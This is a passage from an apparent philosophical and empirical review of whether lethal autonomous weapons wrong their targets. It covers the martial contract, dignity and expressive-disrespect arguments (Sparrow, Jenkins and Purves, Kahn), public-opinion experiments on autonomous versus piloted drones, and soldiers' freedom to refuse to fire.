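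Greater accuracy does not remove this objection, because if the machine has no permission to kill anyone, it has no legitimate targets. Skerker and colleagues extend the argument to civilians whose deaths are a lawful side effect of an attack. They argue that civilians also accept some risk from foreign armies, but only from people who can weigh civilian deaths with proper reluctance.

The civilians killed by mistake never gave anyone permission to target them, so a human who targets them violates their rights just as a machine would. Under the martial contract, the 30 killed by the machine therefore have only the same complaint about being targeted as the 50 whom humans would kill. Any extra wrong the contract identifies falls mainly on the 1,000 intended targets.

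Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma. If the weapon is simple, it is only a tool and the person who launches it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers can give up their rights to it after all. They accept the point about simple weapons. They reply that a sophisticated machine could outperform soldiers without being able to make moral judgements, because many wrongful killings come from misreading the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, or from reacting too slowly. The reply works, but the objection then covers only machines that are too sophisticated to be tools and not sophisticated enough to be moral agents, so it does not apply to simple autonomous weapons.

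The accountant example shows only that permission does not pass to a third party automatically. The client could agree in advance that her accountant may use another firm, and soldiers might likewise allow each other to use machines. One reason to think that soldiers accept the martial contract is that it benefits them and their civilians. A machine that honoured every surrender and killed fewer civilians would seem to benefit both sides more. Skerker and colleagues would answer that only a duty-bearer can have permission to choose whom to kill. But the officer who sends the machine is a duty-bearer, and it is unclear why soldiers could not permit him to make that choice by using a machine.

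The model has other limits. Skerker and colleagues leave aside the more complicated argument they would need for conscripts, who did not volunteer. Many philosophers also reject the moral equality of combatants. They think soldiers fighting an unjust war lose their immunity because they wrongly threaten people. If so, those soldiers did not give up their immunity by agreement, and it is harder to see why it matters whether a human or a machine stops them.

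Skerker and colleagues aim only to explain why many people recoil from killing by machine. They take no position on whether the wrong outweighs the benefits, and one of them admits to finding death by robot no more horrifying than death by terrorist.

### Whether anything sets these weapons apart

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, observes that supporters of a complete ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. They have not agreed on one. Like autonomous weapons, bullets cannot grasp the value of life and missiles in flight cannot show mercy. Human soldiers also kill people for wearing an enemy uniform. A more promising candidate is that nobody decides to kill this particular person, but this is also true of a shell fired into a trench.

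Pop tests two meanings of dignity and finds that neither singles out autonomous weapons. If dignity is a worth that comes from people's ability to govern their own lives, every weapon that kills them destroys that ability. If it is a high rank, like that of a noble, being killed by something lower might be an insult. But Pop objects that animals and viruses would then violate our dignity too. A defender of the rank view could reply that nobody *sends* a virus, and that using one as a weapon might well be an insult. That reply places the wrong in what the sender expresses by using a machine, rather than in the machine that kills.

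Saxton doubts that ordinary death in war is dignified enough for the machine to make much difference. He asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with substantially more dignity than the victims of an autonomous gun would. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks war is dignified as long as humans wage it. But it does not show that the machine adds no wrong, because armies that kill one another's soldiers in terrible ways still have a duty not to mutilate the bodies.

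Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, links dignity closely to basic human rights. According to Zając, he complains that people inflate the word by applying it to humanity as a whole, using it for every immoral act, and using it to express disgust and end the discussion. On Zając's reading, it makes no sense to say "none of my rights were violated but my human dignity was". Sharkey answers the first complaint by noting that each decision to leave a killing to a machine could violate the dignity of the person killed. The other two complaints are harder to answer because critics of autonomous weapons must name the right that the machine violates. The martial contract is the most serious attempt to do so.

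Birnbacher also argues that only civilians' dignity is at stake. Soldiers are "part of the game", whereas civilians often cannot escape the war. He allows that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread, but remotely piloted drones can do that too. His exclusion of soldiers goes too far. As Zając points out, even someone who may lawfully be killed in war can be wronged by how they are killed, for example through treachery or with needless suffering.

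Deane-Peter Baker raises a practical difficulty with the dignity objection in The Strategy Bridge. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can run either autonomously or under remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders usually won't know which mode it was in, so they won't know whether the victim's dignity was violated. Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But he argues that the laws of war exist mostly to reduce physical harm, and that an invisible injury is an awkward basis for regulating weapons. Not knowing the mode would certainly make a ban hard to enforce, but it doesn't answer the dignity objection, because the target's complaint does not depend on what anyone else can see.

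Kahn goes further and argues that dignity can count in the machine's favour. He imagines an officer who must capture a position to prevent atrocities against civilians. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians on the way, but an advanced autonomous weapon would not. Kahn thinks respect for dignity requires the officer to send the machine, even if a well-disciplined company is also available, provided the machine is still better at sparing civilians.

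He supports this by distinguishing basic from non-basic dignity. Torture and slavery violate basic dignity because they severely damage people's ability to direct their own lives. Being killed by a machine may show contempt for a soldier, but the contempt itself does no such damage, so Kahn counts it as a violation of non-basic dignity. He gives priority to protecting basic dignity, which includes protecting civilians from needless attack, though he admits that he asserts this priority somewhat dogmatically. His classification is also open to dispute. If the martial contract is sound, the soldier kept the right not to be killed by a machine. Being killed by one then violates that right as well as showing contempt, and that looks like a violation of something basic.

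Perišić finds that most writers who oppose a ban accept that autonomous weapons might violate dignity but think this is not enough to justify outlawing them. She thinks soldiers' dignity needs protection as well as civilians', and that how people die matters as well as whether they do. But she sees merit on both sides and looks for common ground in human control. A person should always be able to approve or reject an attack, even if a machine proposed the target, and someone should be responsible for the outcome. That would restore a chance of mercy and return the choice of target to someone to whom soldiers can give up their rights, provided that person has the time and information to make a real choice.

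## The claim that delegating killing expresses disrespect

Some versions of the dignity objection hold that delegating killing to a machine is an expressive wrong, one that lies in what an act communicates about a person, apart from the harm it does. A machine cannot insult anyone, so the disrespect comes from the people who send it. On this view, a man killed by a machine would have this complaint against the people who chose it, but he would not have it if a soldier had killed him with the same missile at the same moment.

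### How an act can wrong someone through its meaning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes gave a general account of such wrongs in their 2000 article *Expressive Theories of Law*. They hold that actions express attitudes, as statements do, and that people and governments should express appropriate ones. On their account, a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express an inappropriate attitude towards her, such as contempt.

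Suppose a company dismisses a woman who has worked there for twenty years. Her manager could tell her in person or let the payroll system email her. Either way, she gets the same money and leaves on the same day. Most people would find the email insulting, even if they learned that the manager likes her and only wanted to spare her an awkward meeting. On Anderson and Pildes's view, what an act expresses depends on its public meaning, roughly how people who know the customs and the facts would reasonably interpret it, and the manager's private intention doesn't settle that.

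A majority can also be wrong about what an act expresses. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway carriages for black passengers, reasoning that if black people saw the law as a badge of inferiority, that was only their own interpretation. The law degraded them however comfortable the carriages were and however many white people sincerely denied the insult.

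### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow argues that delegating killing in war to machines expresses disrespect. He grants that machines might outperform people against ships, tanks and aircraft, but still thinks it would be wrong to use them. He means weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, nobody can be sure what they will attack and why, which excludes the Phalanx gun.

He starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*, in which Nagel asks how there can be moral rules between people who are trying to kill each other. Nagel answers that whatever we do to someone intentionally, including killing him, must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy gunner can meet this requirement, because he is responding to the gunner and what the gunner is doing. Killing the gunner's children to distract him would not.

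Sparrow thinks the rule of distinction rests on this relation of respect. A soldier who checks whether someone is a fighter accepts that the person might have a right not to be attacked, and so treats him as a human being. When a machine selects the target, Sparrow argues, nobody decides whether this particular person should live or die, so the relation is missing, and better sensors would not restore it.

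Sparrow sees a difficulty with this argument, which depends on the robot being the killer. We could equally call the robot a tool and say that the officer who launches it does the killing. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does one who lays a landmine or fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If respect is possible with those weapons, it seems possible with an autonomous one. Sparrow points out that advocates who praise a machine for making complex decisions by itself can't easily also call it a mere tool. But he accepts that some planned weapons would probably have no agency at all, and he needs another argument for those.

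Sparrow's expressive argument starts from the claim that what counts as respectful treatment is partly a matter of convention. Armies may use weapons that leave an enemy dying of burns, but they may not mutilate his corpse, which can no longer suffer. He concludes that mutilation is wrong because it expresses contempt for the dead man. He cites an American survey that found much hostility to letting robots kill, and infers that most people already think sending such a robot treats its targets "like vermin". On this argument, the officer who sends the machine does stand in a relation to the people it kills, but a disrespectful one, because the army is in effect telling its enemies that their deaths don't merit a person's attention.

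Defenders of the machine object that the victim dies the same death whether the missile comes from a helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous weapon. Sparrow replies that anyone who calls the machine a tool has to count the whole machine, not just the missile, as the means of killing. That seems right, since the woman in the earlier example could complain about the email even if her manager would have read out the same words.

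### Whether ordinary weapons express the same thing

Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory" and therefore cannot matter morally. If a commander can respect the men in a trench while shelling it, he can also respect them while sending a machine to attack them.

A defender of an expressive theory can reply that physically similar acts can differ in meaning. Burying a body at sea, for example, expresses respect that dumping it overboard doesn't, though the body ends up in the water either way. So the likeness between a shell and an autonomous weapon doesn't prove that using them expresses the same attitude.

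But this defence makes Sparrow rely heavily on how people happen to see the two weapons, and their view may have little to do with respect. Jenkins and Purves cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, whose research found that unfamiliar hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would justify. If people recoil from autonomous weapons mainly because they are new, their reaction is weak evidence of what using the weapons expresses. Sparrow would need to show that people would still recoil once they were used to the weapons and had thought carefully about them.

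Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some means of waging war are evil in themselves. He rejects the usual explanation that such weapons cannot spare civilians, because even anti-personnel mines can do so if an army lays them around a base and marks and fences off the area. He finds the explanation that they cause disproportionate suffering more persuasive, but thinks it also falters when we consider what permitted weapons do to people.

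In a note to the rejoinder, Sparrow concedes that only the most hardline opponents would refuse such a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He adds that anyone willing to use any weapon as soon as it brings a good result doesn't really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves. He states his view more precisely by calling the use of such a weapon "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".

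His objection then no longer implies that the army must refuse the machine for the 1,000 strikes and accept 20 more civilian deaths. The army might be right to use it and still have done something to regret. Whether saving 20 lives justifies the disrespect depends on how serious it is, and calling it a tragedy doesn't settle that.

Sparrow's later *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves, in the words of its subtitle, "From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations". This wider subject challenges the idea of the machine as an officer's tool. If software also chooses which units to send, where they attack and in what order, the officer may have approved only a general plan. It is then harder to say whose attitude towards the dead the operation expresses. A rule that only humans may pull the trigger would not address this problem, because a soldier might still fire every shot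 in such an operation.

### Whose conventions give the act its meaning

Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said nothing would make them do it. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, how much he would have to pay them to burn the bodies instead, and they were just as horrified. Both peoples thought they owed respect to the dead, and disagreed only about how to show it.

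Sparrow likewise thinks the duty to respect an enemy's humanity is fundamental, while social understandings partly determine which acts violate it. In a footnote he accepts that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines. His argument would then eventually cease to apply. He adds that even if a ban succeeds, attitudes could shift as people grow familiar with robots in civilian life. He suspects that outrage at robots killing people would then be more likely to grow, because people have reasons to keep a clear distinction between robots and themselves.

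The objection would therefore hold even against a perfectly accurate machine, but it might no longer hold after twenty years of routine use, because it depends on attitudes that can change. A state could eventually defeat the objection by ignoring it for long enough, and a treaty would help to preserve the attitudes that justify the treaty. Sparrow also says that a successful ban would recognise truths that existed before it. This is consistent with the objection's dependence on attitudes, since the attitudes come before the law, but it means that the truths last only as long as the attitudes do.

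The dismissed employee and her manager share a set of customs, but an army and its enemy may not. Sparrow's survey evidence comes from Americans, who are more likely to send these machines than to be their targets. It is unclear why American attitudes should determine whether a fighter elsewhere is insulted, particularly if people in his own country see no insult.

Sparrow could answer that the law of war supplies shared customs. Nearly every government accepts the rule against mutilating the dead, whatever its people's own funeral rites. But governments have not agreed on a similar rule about autonomous weapons, so for now this answer is weaker when applied to them.

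### If people came to see the machine as the careful option

When fog is too thick for pilots to land safely by hand, an airliner can land on autopilot. Passengers don't take this to mean that the airline considers their lives unworthy of a pilot's attention. They would have more reason to complain if the captain insisted on landing by hand. Using a machine can therefore express care, if people know that it does the job better and that someone chose it for that reason.

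The autopilot serves its passengers while the weapon kills its targets, but Sparrow's account of respect still partly supports the comparison. If checking whether someone has a right not to be attacked acknowledges his humanity, then an officer who picks the machine because it checks more reliably takes more care over that right. This care matters to the civilian whom a soldier would have mistaken for a fighter, and to the fighter trying to surrender. It does much less for a fighter whom the machine correctly identifies and kills.

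In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist and retired US Army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that people who follow a rule can be said to act for a person's sake if following it sometimes benefits her and never harms her. Pfaff infers that using a more precise weapon that puts nobody at greater risk shows respect for the people it might affect, even if no human makes the decision.

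The condition that nobody is at greater risk is hard to meet. A machine that made towns safer but villages more dangerous would fail it, because the army could not claim to be acting for the villagers' sake. Enemy fighters would also be at greater risk if human soldiers would have spared some of them. Pfaff's argument is strongest when every group of civilians becomes safer, and it has little bearing on the intended targets.

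Whether delegating killing expresses disrespect also depends on the army's reasons for doing it. Among the reasons to use such machines, Sparrow lists speed, resistance to jamming and possible savings on training, paying and treating human operators. An army that bought the machine to cut its wage bill would struggle to present the purchase as an act of care, even if civilian deaths fell.

One possible test of disrespect is whether a state would use the same machine around its own citizens. The Strategy Bridge essay says that a state unwilling to use autonomous weapons on its own territory should not use them on an enemy's. A state that did use the machine around its own citizens would have a good answer to the charge that it places little value on foreign lives, though not a complete one, since, as Pfaff says, states often treat their own citizens as mere means too.

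This weakens one of Sparrow's arguments for an early ban. Critics of a ban say we should wait to see how the weapons perform. Sparrow replies that we don't need to wait, because the disrespect lies in using the weapons and not in their effects. But if the meaning of using the machine depends on whether it is the careful option, we need to know its effects to judge whether using it is disrespectful.

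### Disrespect towards the civilians who die

Refusing to use the machine may also express disrespect. Suppose an officer had to explain the refusal to the parents of one of the 50 civilians whom human soldiers killed by mistake. He would have to say that the army had a machine that would have given their daughter a better chance of surviving, but didn't use it because that would have shown disrespect to the men the army was trying to kill. The parents could reasonably ask whether that decision showed disrespect to their daughter.

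Jenkins and Purves suggest that where an army could permissibly send soldiers, sending autonomous weapons is consistent with respect if it would cause fewer civilian casualties. The counter-charge, that an army shows disrespect by refusing the machine, goes further. It rests on the same idea as Sparrow's objection, that our choices should express a proper regard for the people they affect, and doesn't assume that only the number of deaths matters.

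A defender of the dignity objection can reply that refusing to do wrong rarely expresses contempt for the people the wrong would have saved. A surgeon who won't kill one patient to give his organs to five others doesn't show contempt for the five. But the surgeon didn't make the five ill, whereas the army's own strikes kill the civilians. The surgeon would also be taking the one patient's life, while the only wrong in using the machine may be the message this sends. If so, using the machine and refusing it both send a disrespectful message, but refusing it also leads to civilian deaths.

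A better reply is that the army selects its targets on purpose and hits civilians by mistake, and we usually take deliberate acts as stronger evidence of people's attitudes. That is true up to a point, but a drunk driver who doesn't mean to hit anyone still shows how little he cares about other people's safety. Similarly, an army that knows of a safer method and declines it can't treat the resulting deaths as pure accidents.

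Most people today may see nothing insulting in an army that insists on human decisions. If convention settles what an act expresses, that weakens the counter-charge for now, though opinion might shift once the public has seen the machine's record. On Anderson and Pildes's account, the counter-charge could be right even before opinion shifts, because the public can overlook an insult, as it did with the railway carriages.

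### How strong a reason common revulsion gives

People's revulsion at these weapons could be evidence of what sending a machine to kill expresses, or it could itself be a reason to refuse them, because ignoring what people find degrading slights them. The evidence is hard to interpret, since people may oppose the weapons for other reasons, such as fear of malfunctions.

Whether revulsion at killing by machine is a reason in its own right against the practice depends partly on the attitude behind it. Suppose enemy soldiers think it degrading to be killed by a woman. An army need not keep its women out of combat to spare the enemy's feelings, because the attitude rests on contempt for women. Now suppose enemy soldiers think it shameful for a body to lie unburied after sunset. An army that can easily return bodies the same day should do so, even if its own soldiers find the custom pointless.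 Revulsion at killing by machine is more like the belief about burial, since it demeans nobody.

But no decent commander would send soldiers through heavy fire to return the bodies by sunset. Customs like this matter because people matter, so people usually set them aside when a life is at stake, as when paramedics run into a mosque without taking off their boots. If revulsion at autonomous weapons works the same way, it is a good reason to prefer human soldiers who would kill no more civilians than the machine, but a poor reason to accept 20 more deaths.

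However, societies do sometimes accept deaths out of respect for the dead. Many countries allow people to refuse to donate their organs after death, or allow their families to refuse for them, although patients die waiting for transplants. One explanation is that these rules protect people's control over their own bodies, which is more than a shared feeling about what is decent. Governments often override that feeling when nothing else is at stake. For example, a coroner may order an autopsy against a family's religious objections to find out whether a dangerous disease is spreading. So to justify the 20 deaths, Sparrow's objection would probably need to appeal to some right that the machine's targets hold, and revulsion alone doesn't establish one.

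Revulsion can still matter where acting on it would cause few extra deaths. A ban on machines that attack ships and aircraft, for example, would cause few extra civilian deaths. But revulsion may also be weakest in such cases, because a machine that sinks a warship doesn't look as if it is hunting people, even though the crew may drown.

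## Whether public opposition survives when the machine is more accurate

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would accept a machine that made few enough mistakes, and others would refuse even a flawless one. An ordinary poll cannot distinguish these two groups because respondents have to imagine how accurate the machine is. Some researchers have therefore given randomly chosen groups different information about the machine and compared their answers.

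### Early surveys and the argument about them

The research grew out of a legal dispute. In 2012 Human Rights Watch appealed to the Martens clause, a provision of the Hague Convention of 1899 under which people in war keep the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers the case. To find out what the public thought, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013. About 55% opposed the weapons, and she reported on the politics site Good Authority that soldiers and veterans opposed them even more than civilians did.

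*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment that built on an earlier survey. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that they offend the public conscience.

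Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had asked leading questions, because he told people about possible advantages of the weapons but not about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also argued that people who set a moral view aside when their own troops are in danger still hold that view. Some Americans become more willing to accept torture if a pollster tells them that it works, but that doesn't show that they had no moral objection to it. Horowitz replied that he had left out unfavourable conditions because her survey had already found opposition without them, and that politicians will frame the issue for the public anyway.

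Carpenter's point about conscience is a good objection to the conditions Horowitz chose, since protecting one's own troops is partly a matter of national interest. It would be weaker against an experiment about sparing civilians, which Horowitz did not run, because Carpenter accepts that sparing civilians is a moral reason to support the weapons. When Carpenter asked people to explain their views, the vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own side's forces, not civilians. So we can learn little from the early surveys about what people would think of a machine that killed fewer civilians.

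### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In later polls, most opposition seemed to have little to do with mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports an Ipsos poll in 28 countries, in which 62% opposed autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. About 66% of the opponents said letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical failures.

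In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested whether people act on that moral line. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software does. Both keep UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Each respondent read one version of the story and said which drone the commander should use.

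In the table, each odds ratio compares a group with the one above it. A ratio of 2 means the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. The researchers reported the 7% figure, and the other percentages follow from their odds ratios.

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about how the drones compare | – | 7% |
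| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is slightly riskier | 10.2 | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 1.2 | about 66% |

The increase from 13% to 61% is far too large to be due to chance. The increase from 61% to 66% could easily be due to chance, and the one from 7% to 13% disappears in some of the researchers' checks.

A separate survey of 300 Americans helps to explain the 7%. These respondents read the story without risk figures and guessed the risk of hitting the wrong people. Their average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who oppose autonomous weapons in an ordinary poll may therefore often do so expecting the machine to make more mistakes than a human.

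When the risks were equal, about 87% still chose the piloted drone, so worry about mistakes doesn't fully explain the opposition. Some of them may not have believed the figures, but many probably just preferred a human. Most people seem to have that preference, but roughly half of all respondents would give it up for a slightly lower risk to civilians.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, although support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier American result probably doesn't depend on people caring less about how terrorists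 die.

### How many people would refuse the machine at every error rate

About a third of the Americans in the 2022 experiment chose the piloted drone even when it was much riskier for civilians. This is the best available estimate of the share who would refuse the machine however accurate it was. Support for the machine rose steeply once it had a small advantage and then almost levelled off, as we would expect if the remaining third did not care how large the advantage was.

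The estimate is rough, because each person saw only one pair of risks, so nobody could reject the machine at every error rate. It is also probably too high. Some people in that third may have misread the figures, since the researchers included answers from people who failed a question about them. Others may have doubted that a drone's past record would hold in a new village. The researchers also didn't offer anyone a flawless machine, which might have won over a few more people.

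On the other hand, well over a third of people may see something wrong with killing by machine, since the experiment measures only how many think the wrong is decisive. A respondent could choose the autonomous drone because it spares civilians and still think that it wrongs the insurgents. Sparrow similarly came to say that using such a weapon can be a moral tragedy even if it saves lives.

We can't find this group by looking for people with strong moral convictions either. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) distinguishes whether people's attitudes rest on moral conviction from whether they care about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. In two American surveys, moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who is morally certain that armies must not kill civilians may therefore come to support the machine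 when it becomes safer.

### Whether people object on grounds of dignity

A month after the drone experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka questioned 836 of the same people about dignity. They asked how far respondents agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who agreed more strongly were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone, but there was no significant link among those who had read that the piloted drone was riskier.

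That might mean people set dignity aside once civilians' lives are at stake. It might also mean the questions measure dignity badly, since someone who wants terrorists treated with dignity may dislike both drones equally.

In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 41% said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, but 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity. Nobody in the main experiment used the word "dignity" to explain their choice either, though one respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands" and others said that computers lack compassion. Many people evidently share some of the philosophers' unease but don't describe it in terms of dignity.

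Few Americans seem to recognise the dignity argument, which is a problem for Rosert and Sauer's advice that campaigners should put it first. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggest that campaigners argue instead that the machines are both accident-prone and inherently immoral. That may well win more support, but campaigners would still have to drop the claim about accidents if it stopped being true.

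Respondents cared even less about responsibility. When the two drones were equally risky, telling people that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians did not noticeably increase support for the autonomous drone. Most people thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for deaths the autonomous drone caused, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

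Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries early in 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the uses ranged from giving humans information to acting alone. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. These are the average ratings in five of the countries:

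| | Germany | Spain | Taiwan | UK | US |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.08 | 5.22 |
| AI suggests attacks during combat | 4.80 | 5.12 | 5.28 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.87 | 5.06 | 3.89 | 4.31 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide life and death alone | 6.17 | 6.09 | 5.71 | 6.13 | 6.05 |

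People in all nine countries rated the lethal uses lower than the other uses, and they rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the last row. Someone who thinks that machines must never decide life and death alone should give a very low score to a system that destroys enemy units by itself. Part of the explanation may be that the system was for defence and "units" might mean tanks or drones. People may also find it easier to endorse a principle than to apply it. In the United States, 72 of the 1,000 respondents felt unable to judge the principle, while 221 felt unable to judge the system.

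Jungherr and colleagues found that belief in the benefits of AI in general predicted people's ratings of the autonomous lethal system about four times as strongly as principled opposition to such weapons did. This is only a correlation, and they did not vary the system's accuracy. Still, their results give a reason to doubt that everyone who agrees with an absolute rule would refuse a more accurate machine.

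### Evidence that the aversion goes deeper

The psychologists Bigman and Gray found less flexible opposition in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Across their first six studies, people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, medicine, law and war, partly because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. In two of these studies, the dislike persisted even when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray then tested several ways to reduce it, including limiting the machine to advice and making it seem more capable of experience. Some showed promise, but the researchers judged the aversion difficult to eliminate.

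The two sets of results are compatible. Most of the Americans in the drone experiment also preferred a human when the risks were equal, and people can keep a preference that isn't strong enough to decide every choice. People also can't infer from a machine's good outcome that a human would have done worse. If a machine picks the right treatment for a patient, a doctor might have picked it too, so people can prefer the doctor without expecting a worse result.

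In the drone experiment, by contrast, the two groups who read that the piloted drone was riskier could see what harm choosing the human might do. People may also be less averse to a machine when they can compare it directly with the alternative. But the experiment cannot show whether direct comparison has this effect, because every respondent chose between the same two drones.

### What public opinion can settle

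Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. On a modest reading, it confirms that customary law still binds states where treaties have gaps. On a stronger reading, a weapon is unlawful if it offends the public conscience, which would make the surveys important evidence.

Carpenter would measure conscience by asking neutral questions and letting people explain their answers. This avoids leading them, but it doesn't remove their factual assumptions. People who oppose a machine because they think it will kill more civilians may have no objection of conscience to one that kills fewer. Horowitz notes that nothing in the clause rules out weighing consequences, and it would be strange for the public conscience to disregard how many civilians die.

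This doesn't make autonomous weapons acceptable to the public conscience today. The people who chose the autonomous drone approved of an imaginary machine whose safety record they had to take on trust. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka predict that the public will support these weapons if they prove better at telling civilians from fighters. Their prediction is too confident, because a real defence ministry would have to convince people that its figures were true while campaigners disputed them.

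The surveys are also evidence of what sending a machine to kill expresses, to the extent that this depends on how the public understands it. Sparrow inferred from Americans' hostility to these weapons that most people think using them treats the targets like vermin. But people who only expect the machine to make more mistakes would be hostile too, and the 71% who saw no difference in dignity make his inference doubtful, at least for Americans.

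Public opinion doesn't settle what an army owes the people it targets. If most Americans came to approve of torturing prisoners, the prisoners would be wronged just as much as before. And if most people thought killing by machine was degrading, they could be mistaken. The respondents in the drone experiment were also choosing on behalf of Nigerian villagers and insurgents, whose lives were at risk. A survey of the villagers would be better evidence of what they would accept. But a villager who would accept the safer drone cannot give up a neighbour's right not to be killed by a machine, if the neighbour has such a right.

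## Human moral agency and the burden of killing

It could matter that a person decides each killing, even if the people killed have no right to a human killer. A soldier can refuse to fire. He can kill for good or bad reasons, and he may have to live with what he did. Some critics of autonomous weapons think an army loses something valuable when it replaces him with a machine.

### The freedom not to shoot

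In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, like Jenkins and Purves, sees no moral difference between using an autonomous weapon and shelling enemy positions. He therefore doubts that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of enemy soldiers.

Leveringhaus's own objection, the Argument from Human Agency, is about the attacker. A soldier ordered to kill can change his mind until he fires, but an unsupervised autonomous weapon will carry out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision. Leveringhaus thinks losing this chance to reconsider matters because killing is rarely desirable, even when it violates nobody's rights.

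Many accepted weapons also give their users little chance to reconsider. NATO pilots in the Kosovo war bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, though each still had to choose to release the bomb. Leveringhaus accepts that his argument makes such weapons more troubling than people usually assume.

Soldiers sometimes choose not to shoot an enemy they could kill. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German so absorbed in the spring weather that he had exposed himself to their fire, and they scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) retells the story and sides with the sergeant. He adds that about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam did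 shoot at the enemy in combat, so restraint of this kind is uncommon.

Refusing an unlawful order is a more important use of the freedom, because it protects civilians. In 1968, American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Some soldiers refused to take part, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them, whereas a machine might have continued the attack.

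Heller replies that engineers could build the basic rules of war into a weapon so that no commander could make it attack people it had identified as civilians. Arkin has proposed requiring two key-holders to approve any change to those rules. This would stop a rogue officer, but probably not a government that appoints both key-holders. Heller also thinks soldiers obey unlawful orders far more often than they refuse them. He is probably right, but even rare refusals can save many lives.

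Suppose that over a campaign of 1,000 strikes, a machine would cause 20 fewer mistaken deaths than human soldiers. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the government orders a massacre of 5,000 civilians during the campaign, and that refusals by human soldiers would save 2,000 of them. Keeping humans would then save 20 lives on average, which cancels the machine's advantage. So the freedom to refuse could justify accepting 20 more mistaken deaths, but only because it saves as many lives elsewhere. This argument against using the machines is strongest for brutal governments. It is weaker for an army that answers to independent courts, and weaker still if that army's soldiers sometimes start massacres that nobody ordered.

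Leveringhaus thinks a soldier's freedom to hold fire matters even apart from such calculations. But he doesn't treat it as a right of the target, so he allows that a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh it. He asks defenders of the machine to clear a "high justificatory bar" but doesn't say how high. If no soldier would have held fire, it is hard to see why 20 civilians should die to preserve that freedom. An army could reasonably send the machine and still regret losing it.

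### Killing for the right reasons

A man who visits his elderly aunt only to inherit her money does the right thing for the wrong reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that reasons matter in killing too, and that a machine cannot have the right ones.

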